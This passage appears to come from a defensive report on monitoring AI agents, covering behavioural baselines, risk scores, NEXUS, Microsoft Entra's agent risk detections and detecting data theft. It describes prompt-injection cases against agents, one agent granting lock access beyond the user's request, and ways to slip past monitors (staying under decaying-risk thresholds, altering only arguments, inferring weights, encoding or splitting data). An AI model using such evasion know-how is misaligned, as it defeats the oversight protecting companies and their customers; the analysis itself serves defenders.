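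### Learning a whole workflow

A more ambitious baseline describes the complete procedure an agent follows to do its job. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns such procedures from the tool calls recorded at a gateway, without needing the agent's prompt or internal reasoning.

One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. It first fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, then uses a tool to find which departments fit the patient's symptoms, and finally fetches a checklist for each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch those two checklists in either order. A detector that memorised complete sequences would treat the two orders as different behaviour.

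TraceAegis avoids this by assigning each tool to a level. Tools that appear in either order share a level, and tools that must come earlier belong to a higher one. The software then splits each recorded run into short units, such as "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "keywords, recommendation, psychiatry". A language model writes a rule for each unit. It might derive from one run that knee pain leads to orthopaedics and from another that arm pain does, then merge these into a single rule that either symptom may lead to orthopaedics.

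When a new run arrives, TraceAegis splits it in the same way and flags it if any unit has not occurred before. Otherwise, the language model checks whether the conditions fit the rule. A run that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry would fail this second check, even though its steps follow a known order.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on another agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs took steps in an order that was new to the system, and the other half followed a familiar order but contained a mismatch, such as the wrong department. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 289 of the hospital agent's abnormal runs and 280 of the purchasing agent's, with F1 scores of 0.965 and 0.932.

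The comparison with language models that had no learned profile is more informative than these totals. GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of the purchasing agent's 150 mismatches without the profile and 130 with it. *TrajAD* (2026) likewise found that general-purpose models struggle to distinguish abnormal sequences of actions from normal ones. The choice of model still matters, because the smaller Gemma-3-27B caught only 64 of the 150 even with the profile. When the runs were not split into units, DeepSeek-V3's F1 score on the hospital agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 0.948 to 0.499.

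The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. The company's testers attacked the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a configuration file that made it write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences. Liu and colleagues do not report how many false alarms it raised in this trial.

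All three agents follow largely fixed workflows, which is the easiest case for this kind of method. The generated test also seems to have contained equal numbers of harmless and abnormal runs, whereas nearly all of a working agent's runs are harmless. TraceAegis does not measure volume, so a company would need a separate test to catch six thousand look-ups made in the usual order.

Liu and colleagues designed the profile so that new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove old ones. This keeps the profile stable but makes poisoning a particular concern, because one malicious run in the learning data could make its sequence acceptable until somebody finds the run and rebuilds the profile.

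### Graphs of several agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, and an attack may pass through all of them without any single step looking wrong. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents such a system as a graph in which each agent or tool is a point and each message or tool call is an arrow between two points. Before the system starts work, a language model reads the agents' roles and tool descriptions and lists the expected paths and those an attacker might use. Security experts then correct the list. During operation, the monitor adds the actual messages and calls to the graph and examines points, arrows and whole paths.

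Their first case is an e-mail assistant with separate agents for sorting, summarising and replying to messages. A stranger writes to ask what the user is doing right now and says the matter is not urgent. The sorting agent marks the message as low priority, and the replying agent checks the calendar and replies that the user is at dinner with his wife. The assistant's design allows every one of these steps, and checking the calendar before replying is one of its three normal workflows.

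He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected this attack and another in which an e-mail made the assistant forward a malicious link. They count the move from the sorting agent straight to the replying agent as a deviation, but the system is designed to make that move for low-priority messages. Whether it was wrong depends on whether the text of the message warranted low priority. In both cases, therefore, the useful evidence came from the content of the messages and calls, while the graph helped show where the attack entered and how it spread.

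The second case uses Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose system of cooperating agents. A user asks it to process a text file. According to text in the file, the only way to read its contents is to run them as a program. The file also contains a forged conversation in which the user approves this. The coordinating agent passes the program on, and another agent runs it and uploads a settings file to an outside server. SentinelAgent traced the chain from the file to the upload.

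Both demonstrations used attacks the researchers wrote themselves, and neither gives a detection rate or a count of false alarms. He and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the rules, that maintaining the graph may take substantial resources in large systems, and that the monitor relies on language models, which can also make mistakes or be manipulated by hidden instructions. They also found that treating every unexpected path as an attack would cause too many false alarms, so the system looks for specific dangerous paths.

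### Whether agents are predictable enough

Both methods assume that an agent's normal behaviour is regular enough to describe. In *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) argue that agents are in some respects more predictable than people because they work under programmed objectives and constraints. On this view, an agent that only answers support tickets should be easier to profile than an employee who also attends meetings, covers for colleagues and changes jobs.

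TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion article by a security executive at Exabeam, stresses the differences. Agents may work at any hour, contact dozens of services within seconds and decide for themselves how to complete a task, and their permissions may grow over time. Other sceptics add that many agents exist only briefly and that each model update may change how they behave. Neither Huang and colleagues nor the Exabeam executive offers measurements, and Exabeam sells the kind of baseline the article recommends.

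The weakest of these objections is that agents work around the clock. This makes the time of day less useful as a warning sign, but an agent that runs all night, every night, may be more regular than any employee. The article itself concludes that a company should compare an agent's behaviour with that agent's usual pattern instead of with human habits, which supports using baselines.

Variation between runs is a more serious problem. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any difference between runs came from the model.

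Yagubyan compared the order of tools in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one list of tools into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer list. If one run looks up a contact, checks the calendar and sends an e-mail, and another skips the calendar, the lists differ by one change in three, so their similarity is 0.67. Yagubyan scored arguments by the share of values that two runs have in common. A meeting titled "Review" in one run and "Design review" in the other counts as a difference.

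| Type of task | Similarity of tool order | Similarity of arguments | Different tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| Combining several tools | 0.90 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| Finding data | 0.89 | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| Calculation | 0.84 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 | 2.4 |

Across all tasks, average similarity was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. Consistency in tool order varied by model, from 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B. Agents with clear tasks therefore tend to repeat the same procedure, while requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" produce more variety.

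The study does not show whether agents are more predictable than people, because no people took part. It also repeated identical requests, whereas a real support agent receives a different ticket each time and real tools return changing data, both of which would add variation. The models tested are older than the ones companies now use.

Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did not predict whether a run completed its task correctly, and called them benign. For detecting attacks, however, the arguments may be the most important part. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions. With only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments, the best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.64. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random attacked session above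 a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A classifier of the same design that could use the text of the arguments and responses reached 0.917.

The attacks in this collection mostly changed a tool's inputs or outputs and left the choice of tools alone, so the collection favours monitoring content over monitoring order. But a real attacker could do the same, for example by having the support agent send its usual e-mail after every look-up to a different address. An attacker can therefore often leave the order of tool calls unchanged, although that is the feature agents repeat most consistently, while the arguments that reveal the attack vary from run to run anyway. In one set of tests, when attackers changed only the arguments, the classifier caught just 37% of the attacks. Zavrak suggests that replacing a single file path or document number may fall within normal variation.

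Yagubyan's shortcut has a similar weakness. Yagubyan recommends comparing only the first two tool calls with a reference run, because 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps. This may find unreliable runs with little computation, but it can miss an injected instruction, which takes effect only after the agent has read it, possibly many calls later.

Zavrak's work also shows that overlap between training and test tasks can make a baseline look better than it is. When the same tasks appeared in both sets, the AUROC for tool names and sizes rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because the classifier had learned to recognise the tasks. A baseline built on the same features may do well for months, then raise false alarms or miss attacks when the agent receives a new kind of work.

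There is little evidence on model updates. Zavrak could do no better than chance at telling, from tool names and sizes alone, whether one particular model had produced a harmless session. This suggests that changing the model might leave those features much the same, although the sample contained few sessions from that model. Yagubyan's results, however, suggest that switching from GPT-4.1-mini to Llama 3.3 would make the order of tools noticeably less regular. Neither study compared an agent before and after an actual update.

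Sharif addresses this by requiring a signed record of every deployment change. The system raises an alert if the agent's behaviour shifts abruptly without one. When there is a record, the security team knows when to start relearning the agent's normal behaviour. This does not cover a vendor that changes a hosted model without telling its customers, and an attacker may exploit the relearning period.

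There is a fairly strong case that an agent with a narrow job and a fixed workflow behaves predictably, at least in the order of its actions. The evidence leans against this for a general assistant that receives open-ended requests. A company can improve its chances of learning what is normal by keeping a separate baseline for each type of task, since a single average across support tickets and month-end reports would not describe either accurately.

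### Agents without a history

A new agent has no history, so a monitor that flags new behaviour raises an alarm the first time the agent uses any tool or table. Turning off alarms during a learning period avoids this but leaves the agent unmonitored when its configuration is least tested. Even a month may be too short, because a tool the agent needs only at the end of each quarter will still look new.

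Agents that exist for only a few minutes do not run long enough to build their own baseline. The company can attach the baseline to the role, so that every temporary agent created to answer tickets starts with the record of earlier ones. For a similar reason, Sharif would allow signed baselines to move with an agent between environments. A peer group can also supply the first baseline, provided that the new agent does the same work.

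Trial runs can also show what is normal for an agent. Yagubyan suggests running an agent several times on each type of task before deployment to establish its usual sequence of tools. A company could repeat the runs after a model update and compare the results. Trial data will not include every kind of customer or fault, so the limits have to be loose at first.

The agent's documentation provides a standard of normal behaviour without requiring any runs. SentinelAgent derives its expected paths from the configuration. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's measured behaviour over 30 days with what its developer has declared. In its example, the developer promises responses in under 200 milliseconds but the measured time is 220, which could mean an overloaded server, a changed model or tampering. The paper also cautions that nobody can fully predict an agent's behaviour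 from its specification.

*BekchiAI* (2026) describes a monitoring platform that uses an even shorter history, which is the agent's plan for the current task. It compares the tools the agent planned to use with those it called, and lists any that were unplanned or planned but not called. If a support agent plans a look-up and a reply but then exports a file, the platform would list the export even on the agent's first day. The check is weaker if the agent reads a malicious ticket before it writes the plan, because the ticket may cause it to include the export in the plan.

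None of these substitutes helps much if the agent was harmful from the start. Sharif acknowledges that behaviour analytics cannot detect a malicious agent that always stays within its baseline. If a tampered support agent copies every tenth customer record to an outside server from its first day, the baseline will include both the server and the copying. To find the tampering, someone has to check the agent's code, tools and permitted destinations before the system begins to learn.

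## Turning deviations into a risk score

One action can depart from the baseline in several ways. The support agent may read an unusually large number of records from a table it has never used, when no other support agent behaves this way. Products usually reduce these departures to a single number, which often combines how unusual the action is, how likely it is to be harmful, and how much harm it could do. A few invented actions by the support agent show how much these three quantities can differ.

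| Action | How unusual | How likely to be harmful | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the list of public holidays for the first time | Very | Hardly at all | Almost none |
| Exports every invoice for the auditors, once a year | Very | Hardly at all | Large |
| Sends a refund to a bank account that the customer changed an hour ago | Slightly | Fairly | One refund |
| Copies records each night to an attacker's server, as it has since its first day | Not at all | Certain | Large |

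The baseline measures only how unusual an action is. To estimate how likely the action is to cause harm, the company needs to know how similar actions turned out in the past. It also needs to know what data and systems the action touches, so that it can estimate how much harm is possible. With good estimates of both, the monitoring system could multiply them to get an expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 50% chance of losing $2,000 both give an expected loss of $1,000, so the two would deserve equal attention.

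When nobody has labelled past activity as good or bad, the system has no estimate of likelihood and uses the deviation score instead. This works acceptably if most harmful actions are unusual. For the examples in the table, though, it would put the auditors' export near the top of the queue and the nightly copying at the bottom.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In a normal working hour the support agent reads 40 records on average, with a standard deviation of 10. One afternoon it reads 95 in an hour, from a table it has never used. The z-score is (95 − 40) / 10 = 5.5. The monitoring system caps z-scores at 6 and divides by 6, which gives 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores three other features on the same scale and takes a weighted average of the four scores.

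| Component | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| Resource never used before | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| Choice of tool | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Comparison with peers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.100 |
| **Deviation score** | | | **0.715** |

The system then multiplies the deviation score, about 0.72, by the sensitivity of the data. The risk score is 0.72 if the table contains bank details, which have a sensitivity of 1.0, and 0.21 if it contains newsletter preferences, which have a sensitivity of 0.3. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, only the first case would raise an alarm.

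The same formula scores the theft of six thousand records too low. The number of records and the comparison with peers both score the full 1.0, but the novelty component scores 0 because the agent uses the customer table every day. The look-up tool again scores 0.2. The total is 0.3 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.54, which is lower than the score for 95 records from an unfamiliar table. The cap makes a z-score of 230 count no more than a z-score of 6, and the familiar table lowers the total.

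Taking the largest component instead of the average would give the theft a score of 1.0, but it would give the same score to the first use of the public holiday list. One compromise is to keep the average but also raise an alarm when any single component is extreme. The estimate of harm also needs to grow with the number of records, because the bank details of 95 people and of six thousand people both get a sensitivity of 1.0.

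A weakness of multiplication is that an action with a deviation score near zero gets a risk score near zero, however much damage it could do. Suppose an agent deletes temporary databases every night, and one night it uses the same tool to delete the live one. If the baseline doesn't distinguish between databases, the deletion looks routine. A fixed rule that raises an alarm whenever an agent deletes a live database would cover this case.

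Sharif's draft specification defines a similar weighted score with four components: the event rate, the event category, the choice of tool and the agreement with peers. A score of 0 means behaviour identical to the baseline, and 1 means the largest deviation that occurred during the baseline period. The scale therefore depends on each agent's past behaviour. If the baseline period includes one very unusual but legitimate day, a theft that deviates half as much may score only about 0.5. None of the four components measures possible harm, and Sharif leaves the weights to whoever builds the system.

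The draft illustrates the method with an online shop's agent, which normally makes payments of around $40 and produces eight events a minute. An injected instruction makes it attempt $5,000 payments to a new recipient through a payment network it rarely uses, and it produces 15 events in 30 seconds. Sharif lists four signals: the unusual network, the new recipient, the faster event rate, and the rise in payments from 40% to 100% of the agent's activity. Together they push the score over the threshold, and the system recommends suspending the agent.

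Sharif gives no weights or component values for this case, so nobody can check whether the score would cross a threshold. The list also leaves out the most alarming fact, that each payment is about 125 times the usual amount. If the attacker had asked for a single $5,000 payment, the event rate and the share of payments would have stayed close to normal, but a component for the money at stake would still have been unusually high.

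### Adding up small deviations

A thief who controls the support agent could take a few extra records every hour and keep each hour's score low. To catch this, the system can carry part of each hour's risk over to the next:

`R_t = k·R_(t-1) + r_t`

Here r_t is the new risk in hour t, R_t is the running total, and k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old total that survives each hour. If every hour adds the same amount r, the total after n hours is:

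`R_n = r·(1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1)) = r·(1 − k^n) / (1 − k)`

Suppose each hour adds 0.1. With k = 0.9, the total reaches about 0.65 after ten hours and approaches 1.0 if the activity continues. With k = 0.5, it levels off just below 0.2 within ten hours, because old risk fades as fast as new risk arrives. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would catch the thief in the seventh hour if k is 0.9, but would never catch them if k is 0.5.

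The same formula gives the amount of risk an attacker can add each hour without being detected. The total can never exceed r / (1 − k), so an attacker stays below a threshold of 0.5 by keeping each hour's risk under 0.5 × (1 − k). That limit is 0.25 when k = 0.5 and 0.05 when k = 0.9.

A long memory also prolongs the effect of innocent events. If the agent scores 0.72 on a legitimate new assignment, its total takes 13 hours to fall below 0.2 when k = 0.9 and two hours when k = 0.5. In the meantime, smaller deviations can set off an alarm they would not have set off alone. An analyst who clears the assignment should therefore be able to remove its contribution from the total.

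Some systems might keep only the highest recent score instead of a sum. Ten events of 0.1 then count as 0.1, so the slow theft doesn't stand out. Adding them without decay gives 1.0, which ranks them above a single event of 0.72. But a sum grows with how much work an agent does. If a busy agent makes 150 harmless calls an hour and each scores 0.01, it adds 1.5 an hour, and with k = 0.9 its total settles at 15. The system can avoid this by ignoring scores below a minimum, or by comparing the hourly sum with the agent's usual hourly sum.

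Sums also count a single cause many times. One new assignment may produce ten deviations with the same innocent explanation. The formula for combining independent probabilities has the same fault. If each of ten events had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one was harmful would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. But ten reads for one assignment are probably all harmless or all harmful, so the true figure could be much closer to 10%. Showing the analyst both the running total and the highest single score is sensible, because a high total with a low maximum suggests slow theft or a busy agent, while a high maximum points to one event the analyst can examine straight away.

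### Calibration and the NEXUS monitor

The combined probability above makes sense only if a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance of harm. A score is calibrated if it matches outcomes in this way, so that about 70% of actions scoring 0.7 turn out to be harmful. Nobody has checked the 0.72 in the worked example against outcomes, so it can be used to rank actions but not as a 72% chance of harm.

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, built a monitor with a calibrated score. Unlike behaviour analytics, it has no baseline for the individual agent. It uses examples that the researchers labelled to estimate the probability that an action is unsafe, which a deviation score does not measure.

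The agent first writes a plan, a list of the tool calls it intends to make. Each step includes the arguments, the permissions it needs, the estimated cost, and flags for sensitive data and for effects that nobody can undo. NEXUS examines the plan before any tool runs. Nine fixed rules look for the following:

- missing permissions
- irreversible actions
- access to sensitive data
- network access
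- spending over budget
- suspicious patterns
- changes that weaken security settings
- operations with a very broad scope, such as "all files"
- privileged actions prompted by untrusted material

Each violation has a severity of low, medium, high or critical. A separate check searches the arguments for passwords, sensitive file paths and suspicious web addresses.

The learned score uses nine features of the plan. Four are counts of steps: the total, and the numbers involving files, databases and the network. Two more are the estimated cost and the number of different kinds of tool. The last three record whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something. After putting the features on a common scale, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature x by a learned weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum to a number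 between 0 and 1:

`p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₉x₉))`

Such a model may rank plans well and still be overconfident. Platt scaling corrects this by passing the model's raw output s through a second logistic curve, `1 / (1 + e^−(A·s + B))`. The researchers chose A and B to match the outcomes of 60 plans they had kept out of the first fit.

Hossain and colleagues measured the improvement with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted plans into bins by score, took the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of plans that were actually unsafe, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of plans in its bin. Platt scaling reduced the error from 0.085 to 0.013. They call this the lowest error of the methods they tried, although their own table gives 0.012 for isotonic regression. A more serious limitation is that the test was small. It spread 128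 plans over 15 bins, so an average bin held eight or nine plans, and one more unsafe plan would have changed the share of unsafe plans in that bin by about 12 percentage points.

Another result in the paper casts doubt on the figure of 0.013. When Hossain and colleagues used the score alone with a threshold of 0.70, it flagged 39 of the 103 unsafe test plans and none of the 25 safe ones. Of the 89 plans that scored below 0.70, 64 (72%) were unsafe. If the score were calibrated, fewer than 70% of those plans would be unsafe, and far fewer if many of them had low scores. The two results are consistent only if nearly all 89 plans scored just under 0.70.

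Even perfect calibration would apply only to the mix of plans in the test, about 80% of which were unsafe. A score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 that a plan is unsafe, which is slightly lower than the odds for an average test plan (103 to 25, or about 4 to 1). Suppose that only one in a thousand of a working agent's plans is unsafe, and that safe and unsafe plans otherwise resemble those in the test. A plan that scores 0.75 would then have about a 0.07% chance of being unsafe. A company would have to label its own agents' plans and recalibrate the score on them.

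### What the score adds to the rules

NEXUS uses its score only when rule violations alone don't determine how to handle a plan. It blocks any plan with two or more critical violations. If there is exactly one, it blocks the plan when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm. It also asks for confirmation if there is a high-severity violation, and sends the plan back to the agent for revision if there is a medium one. If no violation determines the outcome, it still asks for confirmation when the score is 0.70 or more.

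In the main test, NEXUS stopped or questioned 97 of the 103 unsafe plans and one of the 25 safe ones. The rules without the score gave the same result. Adding the score only changed the response to 35 plans from "confirm" to "block". All 35 changes were correct according to the labels, and they raised the share of plans that received the right response from 37% to 64%. The researchers generated the plans from their own templates and describe results of this kind as upper bounds. The training, threshold-setting and test sets they describe add up to 491 plans, but the whole collection contains 428, so some of the sets must overlap.

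Two outside collections gave less encouraging results. On R-Judge, a public set of agent records, NEXUS detected seven more unsafe cases than the rules alone, which could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The gain also seems to have come from a new rule rather than from the score. The rule flags permanent access granted by an agent. In one case, a user wanted a guest to have access to a smart lock between 2 and 3 p.m., and the agent granted it permanently.

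The other collection, AgentHarm, pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that often need the same tools. Only about half of the plans NEXUS flagged were harmful, and its F1 score was 0.591, lower than the 0.667 it would have scored by flagging every plan. Hossain and colleagues had removed the text of the requests, so the data did not show what each plan was for. A support agent's plan to export a customer's records likewise looks the same whether the customer or a stalker asked for it.

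The researchers also wrote 200 harder plans that avoid the vocabulary of the rules. NEXUS stopped or questioned 16 of the 35 safe ones. The paper gives three incompatible figures for the share of unsafe plans that got through: 6% from the headline recall, 14% from the table of decisions, and 21% from a separate list of results. NEXUS never sent a plan back for revision, although that was the right response for 40 of them. GPT-4o, an older language model, chose the right response for 56% of plans, compared with 44% for NEXUS, but took about 1.2 seconds per plan. NEXUS takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so a company could run it on every plan and send only the doubtful ones to a language model.

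### Memory instead of a running total

Whereas R_t is a single running total, NEXUS tracks four things during a session: which sensitive items the agent has seen, which permissions it has gathered, how many unsafe actions it has attempted, and how much it has spent. In one test session, an agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it and then sends the contents to an outside address. Each step passes when NEXUS checks it alone, but when NEXUS also uses its record of the session, it links the outgoing message to the file.

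Hossain and colleagues tested the memory on 120 sessions, 95 of which became unsafe. NEXUS caught all 95 with the memory, compared with none without it, and raised no false alarms in the 25 harmless sessions. The result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers wrote the sessions themselves, and most of the attack types match an item in the memory. For example, one type is repeated unsafe attempts, which the memory counts. Zero false alarms in only 25 harmless sessions is also compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 14%.

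Still, a running total cannot show how events are connected. In the file example, it reflects the small risk that each of the three events added, but not that the third sent out what the first had read. The total would be the same if the agent had read a sensitive file and then e-mailed a colleague about lunch. If the memory covers only the current session, however, it would miss an attacker who reads the file today and sends it tomorrow. A slowly decaying total might still register that.

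### Microsoft's risk levels for agents

Entra ID Protection is the part of Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, that looks for compromised accounts. Microsoft's documentation lists six detections for a version that builds a baseline for each agent.

| Detection | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources that it does not usually access |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual |
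| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach resources for which it has no authorisation |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whom Microsoft already rates as risky |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised |
| Threat intelligence | The agent's activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft |

Only the detections for unfamiliar resources and sign-in spikes are described as comparing activity with the agent's own past behaviour. Neither is likely to flag the six thousand reads, which involve one ordinary sign-in and a familiar database.

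Entra rates risk as low, medium or high. For user accounts, Microsoft defines the level as its confidence that an unauthorised party knows the account's credentials. A high level therefore means strong evidence of compromise and does not measure the damage the account could do. If the levels for agents have the same meaning, an agent that can only read the canteen menu could rank above one that can change salaries. The definition would also fit poorly when an injected instruction redirects an agent, since nobody has stolen its credentials.

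Entra also accumulates risk, at least for people. *Microsoft Entra ID Protection*, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, quotes a description of a "compounded user risk score" that combines signals from several security products within the same time window. Old risk fades gradually in the formula for R_t, but in Entra low-level user risks expire after six months, and medium and high ones stay until somebody resolves or dismisses them.

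An administrator's verdict can change an agent's risk level. "Confirm compromise" sets it to high. "Confirm safe" and "dismiss risk" both clear the current risk, but "confirm safe" also tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. Dismissing the risk is the more cautious choice for an event such as the auditors' annual export, because if the administrator confirms it as safe, a thief who later makes a similar export may go unnoticed.

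In May 2026, Microsoft's documentation described all six detections as offline, meaning Entra calculates them after the sign-in. For user accounts, Microsoft says offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, compared with five to ten minutes for real-time ones. If the same delay applied to agents, the support agent could take six thousand records on two successive days before an alarm appeared.

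It is uncertain whether the six detections still run offline. Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026), dated 17 June, announced general availability from early July, but the notice concerned licensing and release dates. In October, Microsoft added Dynamic Agent Risk, a separate, broader assessment that is updated continuously, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) reports no change to the Entra detections.

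Dynamic Agent Risk uses data from identity systems, devices, networks and the agent's own activity. It considers the agent's configuration, the resources the agent can reach, the potential impact, and signs that the agent is drifting from what its user or organisation intended. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* describes the result as a risk calculated for what the agent is attempting to do. It accounts for harm, which is the main gap in Entra's levels. But it combines likelihood and harm in one assessment, and Help Net Security's account includes no formula or weights.

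### What unpublished weights hide

The choice of weights can determine whether the monitor raises an alarm. In the worked example, weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 gave a deviation score of 0.72. If the vendor had chosen 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, the same hour of activity would have scored 0.47, below the threshold of 0.5. Someone who sees only the final score cannot tell whether it is low because the agent behaved normally or because the vendor gave little weight to new resources.

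Hidden weights can also conceal double counting. The number of records and the comparison with peers both rise when the agent reads more, so volume can account for up to half of the total score. If the vendor changes the weights in an update, an agent's score may jump without any change in its behaviour, and an analyst who doesn't know about the update may look for an attack that never happened.

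Some of the choices in a risk score are value judgments, such as how much weight to give each kind of harm. A hospital may care more about a leak of patient records than about an hour's interruption, while a stock exchange may take the opposite view. A vendor that fixes the weights makes this decision for both customers, and they can't object to the weights if they haven't seen them.

Builders have reason to keep the weights and the threshold secret, because an attacker who knows them can calculate how much to steal without raising an alarm. Sharif's draft requires the builder to publish the weights to those who receive the alerts, so that they can audit them, but forbids giving thresholds or rule weightings to unauthenticated parties. The monitored agents must not learn the thresholds either. Sharif also recommends some randomness in the thresholds, which makes them harder to work out but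 means that the same action may raise an alarm one time and not another.

Hossain and colleagues released NEXUS's code and trained scorer, so any customer can check what raises or lowers the score, but an attacker can also run a copy and rewrite a plan until it passes. NEXUS also gives a reason for each decision, such as the rule that a plan broke or the threshold that its score crossed. These reasons are often more useful to an analyst than the scorer's weights.

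A vendor might therefore show the components of each alarm and keep only the weights secret. In the worked example, the analyst would see values of 0.92, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5 and could start by asking why the agent had used a new table. But if the score is a weighted sum of four components, anyone who can see the scores and components of four alarms with sufficiently different values can solve for the weights.

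## Detecting misuse of sensitive data

In the worked example of the risk score, bank details had a sensitivity of 1.0 and newsletter preferences 0.3. A monitoring system can use these values only if it can identify the type of data the agent has read, and the tool call rarely shows this. For example, a request for customer 40218's record looks the same whether the record contains a postcode or ten years of medical bills.

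### How a monitor recognises sensitive data

The simplest way for a monitor to identify sensitive data is to read a label, a tag such as "Confidential" that a person or program attaches to a file. A label can record facts that no program could work out from the text, such as that an ordinary-looking price list belongs to an unannounced merger. But people sometimes forget to apply labels.

Pattern matching needs no labels. It searches text for identifiers with a known format, such as payment card numbers. Many such identifiers contain a built-in check. For a card number, the program starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, which developers use for testing, the total is 30. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes, so a shop that issues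 10,000 order numbers of that length a day would produce about a thousand false matches. Most products therefore also look for nearby words such as "expiry date".

A company can also classify a whole data store, for instance by marking everything in the payroll database as confidential. This takes little work and covers records that have no recognisable pattern. But it is crude, because bank details and newsletter preferences in the same customer database get the same rating. When an agent exports records to a temporary folder, the copy gets the folder's rating instead of the database's.

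Some sensitive material gets past all of these methods. For example, a monitor may not flag a manager's notes on planned redundancies if they are saved without a label in an ordinary folder and contain no card numbers. Agents make the problem worse because they rewrite what they read. If an agent reads a labelled report and then writes in an e-mail that the Leeds office will close in March, the e-mail has no label and may share no phrases with the report. An agent can also spell out a card number in words, split it between two messages or encode it.

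The monitor can catch paraphrases by applying the source's rating to whatever the agent writes next. After the agent opens the redundancy report, everything it sends during that task counts as confidential, regardless of wording. This causes many false alarms. For example, if a support agent looks up bank details at the start of a ticket, the monitor would flag a later message telling the customer the opening hours as a leak of confidential data. Resetting the rating with each new ticket helps, unless the agent retains memory between tickets.

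### Signals of misuse

The support agent reads sensitive records all day, so the monitor needs evidence that a particular read isn't part of the agent's work. One sign is that the agent reads more records than its task requires. If the event record includes the ticket number, the monitor can count reads of customer records unrelated to the ticket. Suppose a thief makes the agent read one extra record on every fifth ticket, or 20 a day. The daily total rises from 250 to 270, an increase of less than one standard deviation, but the thief collects 7,300 records in a year. Comparing each read with its ticket could flag the first extra record. For an open-ended task that names no customers, the monitor can only compare the number of reads with that of similar tasks.

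An agent's first visit to a data store is weaker evidence of misuse, since a new assignment can also cause one. The store's classification helps distinguish the two. A support agent might well have a reason to open a new database of returned goods, but it has hardly any reason to open the payroll. A general assistant that searches all of a company's mail and files to answer questions will soon have opened most stores, so first visits become rare.

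The monitor can also compare the agent's access with the user's. Suppose an intern who cannot open the salary file asks the finance agent what a regional manager earns. The agent has permission to read the file, so it answers. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. To detect it, the monitor needs a record of who asked and whether that person could have opened the file directly. Some differences in access are legitimate. For example, a customer has no account on the customer database but is still entitled to hear about their own order.

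The most direct sign of theft is an agent reading sensitive data and then sending data out, but the support agent also does this on every ticket, when it looks up an order and replies. The monitor therefore has to check whether the data concerns the recipient. It can also search outgoing messages for pieces of what the agent has read. Message size is a poor indicator, since a stolen password may be only 12 characters long. An agent can also send data without e-mail. When a program requests a web page or an image, the server receives the address, which can contain data.

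A decoy record is a false entry that no legitimate task should touch, such as an invented customer who will never write in. If an agent opens it, the monitor can raise an alarm without consulting any baseline. Suppose d of the database's N records are decoys and a thief takes k records at random. The chance of touching at least one decoy is approximately:

`P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^d`

If 50 of 100,000 records are decoys, 6,000 reads have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. A thief who reads 20 records a day has a 26% chance of hitting one within a month and a 98% chance within a year. Decoys can therefore detect slow theft, which a moving average tends to miss because it adjusts to gradual changes.

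Decoy records are less useful against a thief who wants one named customer's file. Backups and the auditors' annual export will also read every decoy, so the company has to exempt both. In a store of documents, an agent may find a decoy through an innocent search and repeat its invented contents to a user. Decoys therefore work better in stores where the agent looks up individual records than in stores it searches by topic.

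### Private data, untrusted content and an outside channel

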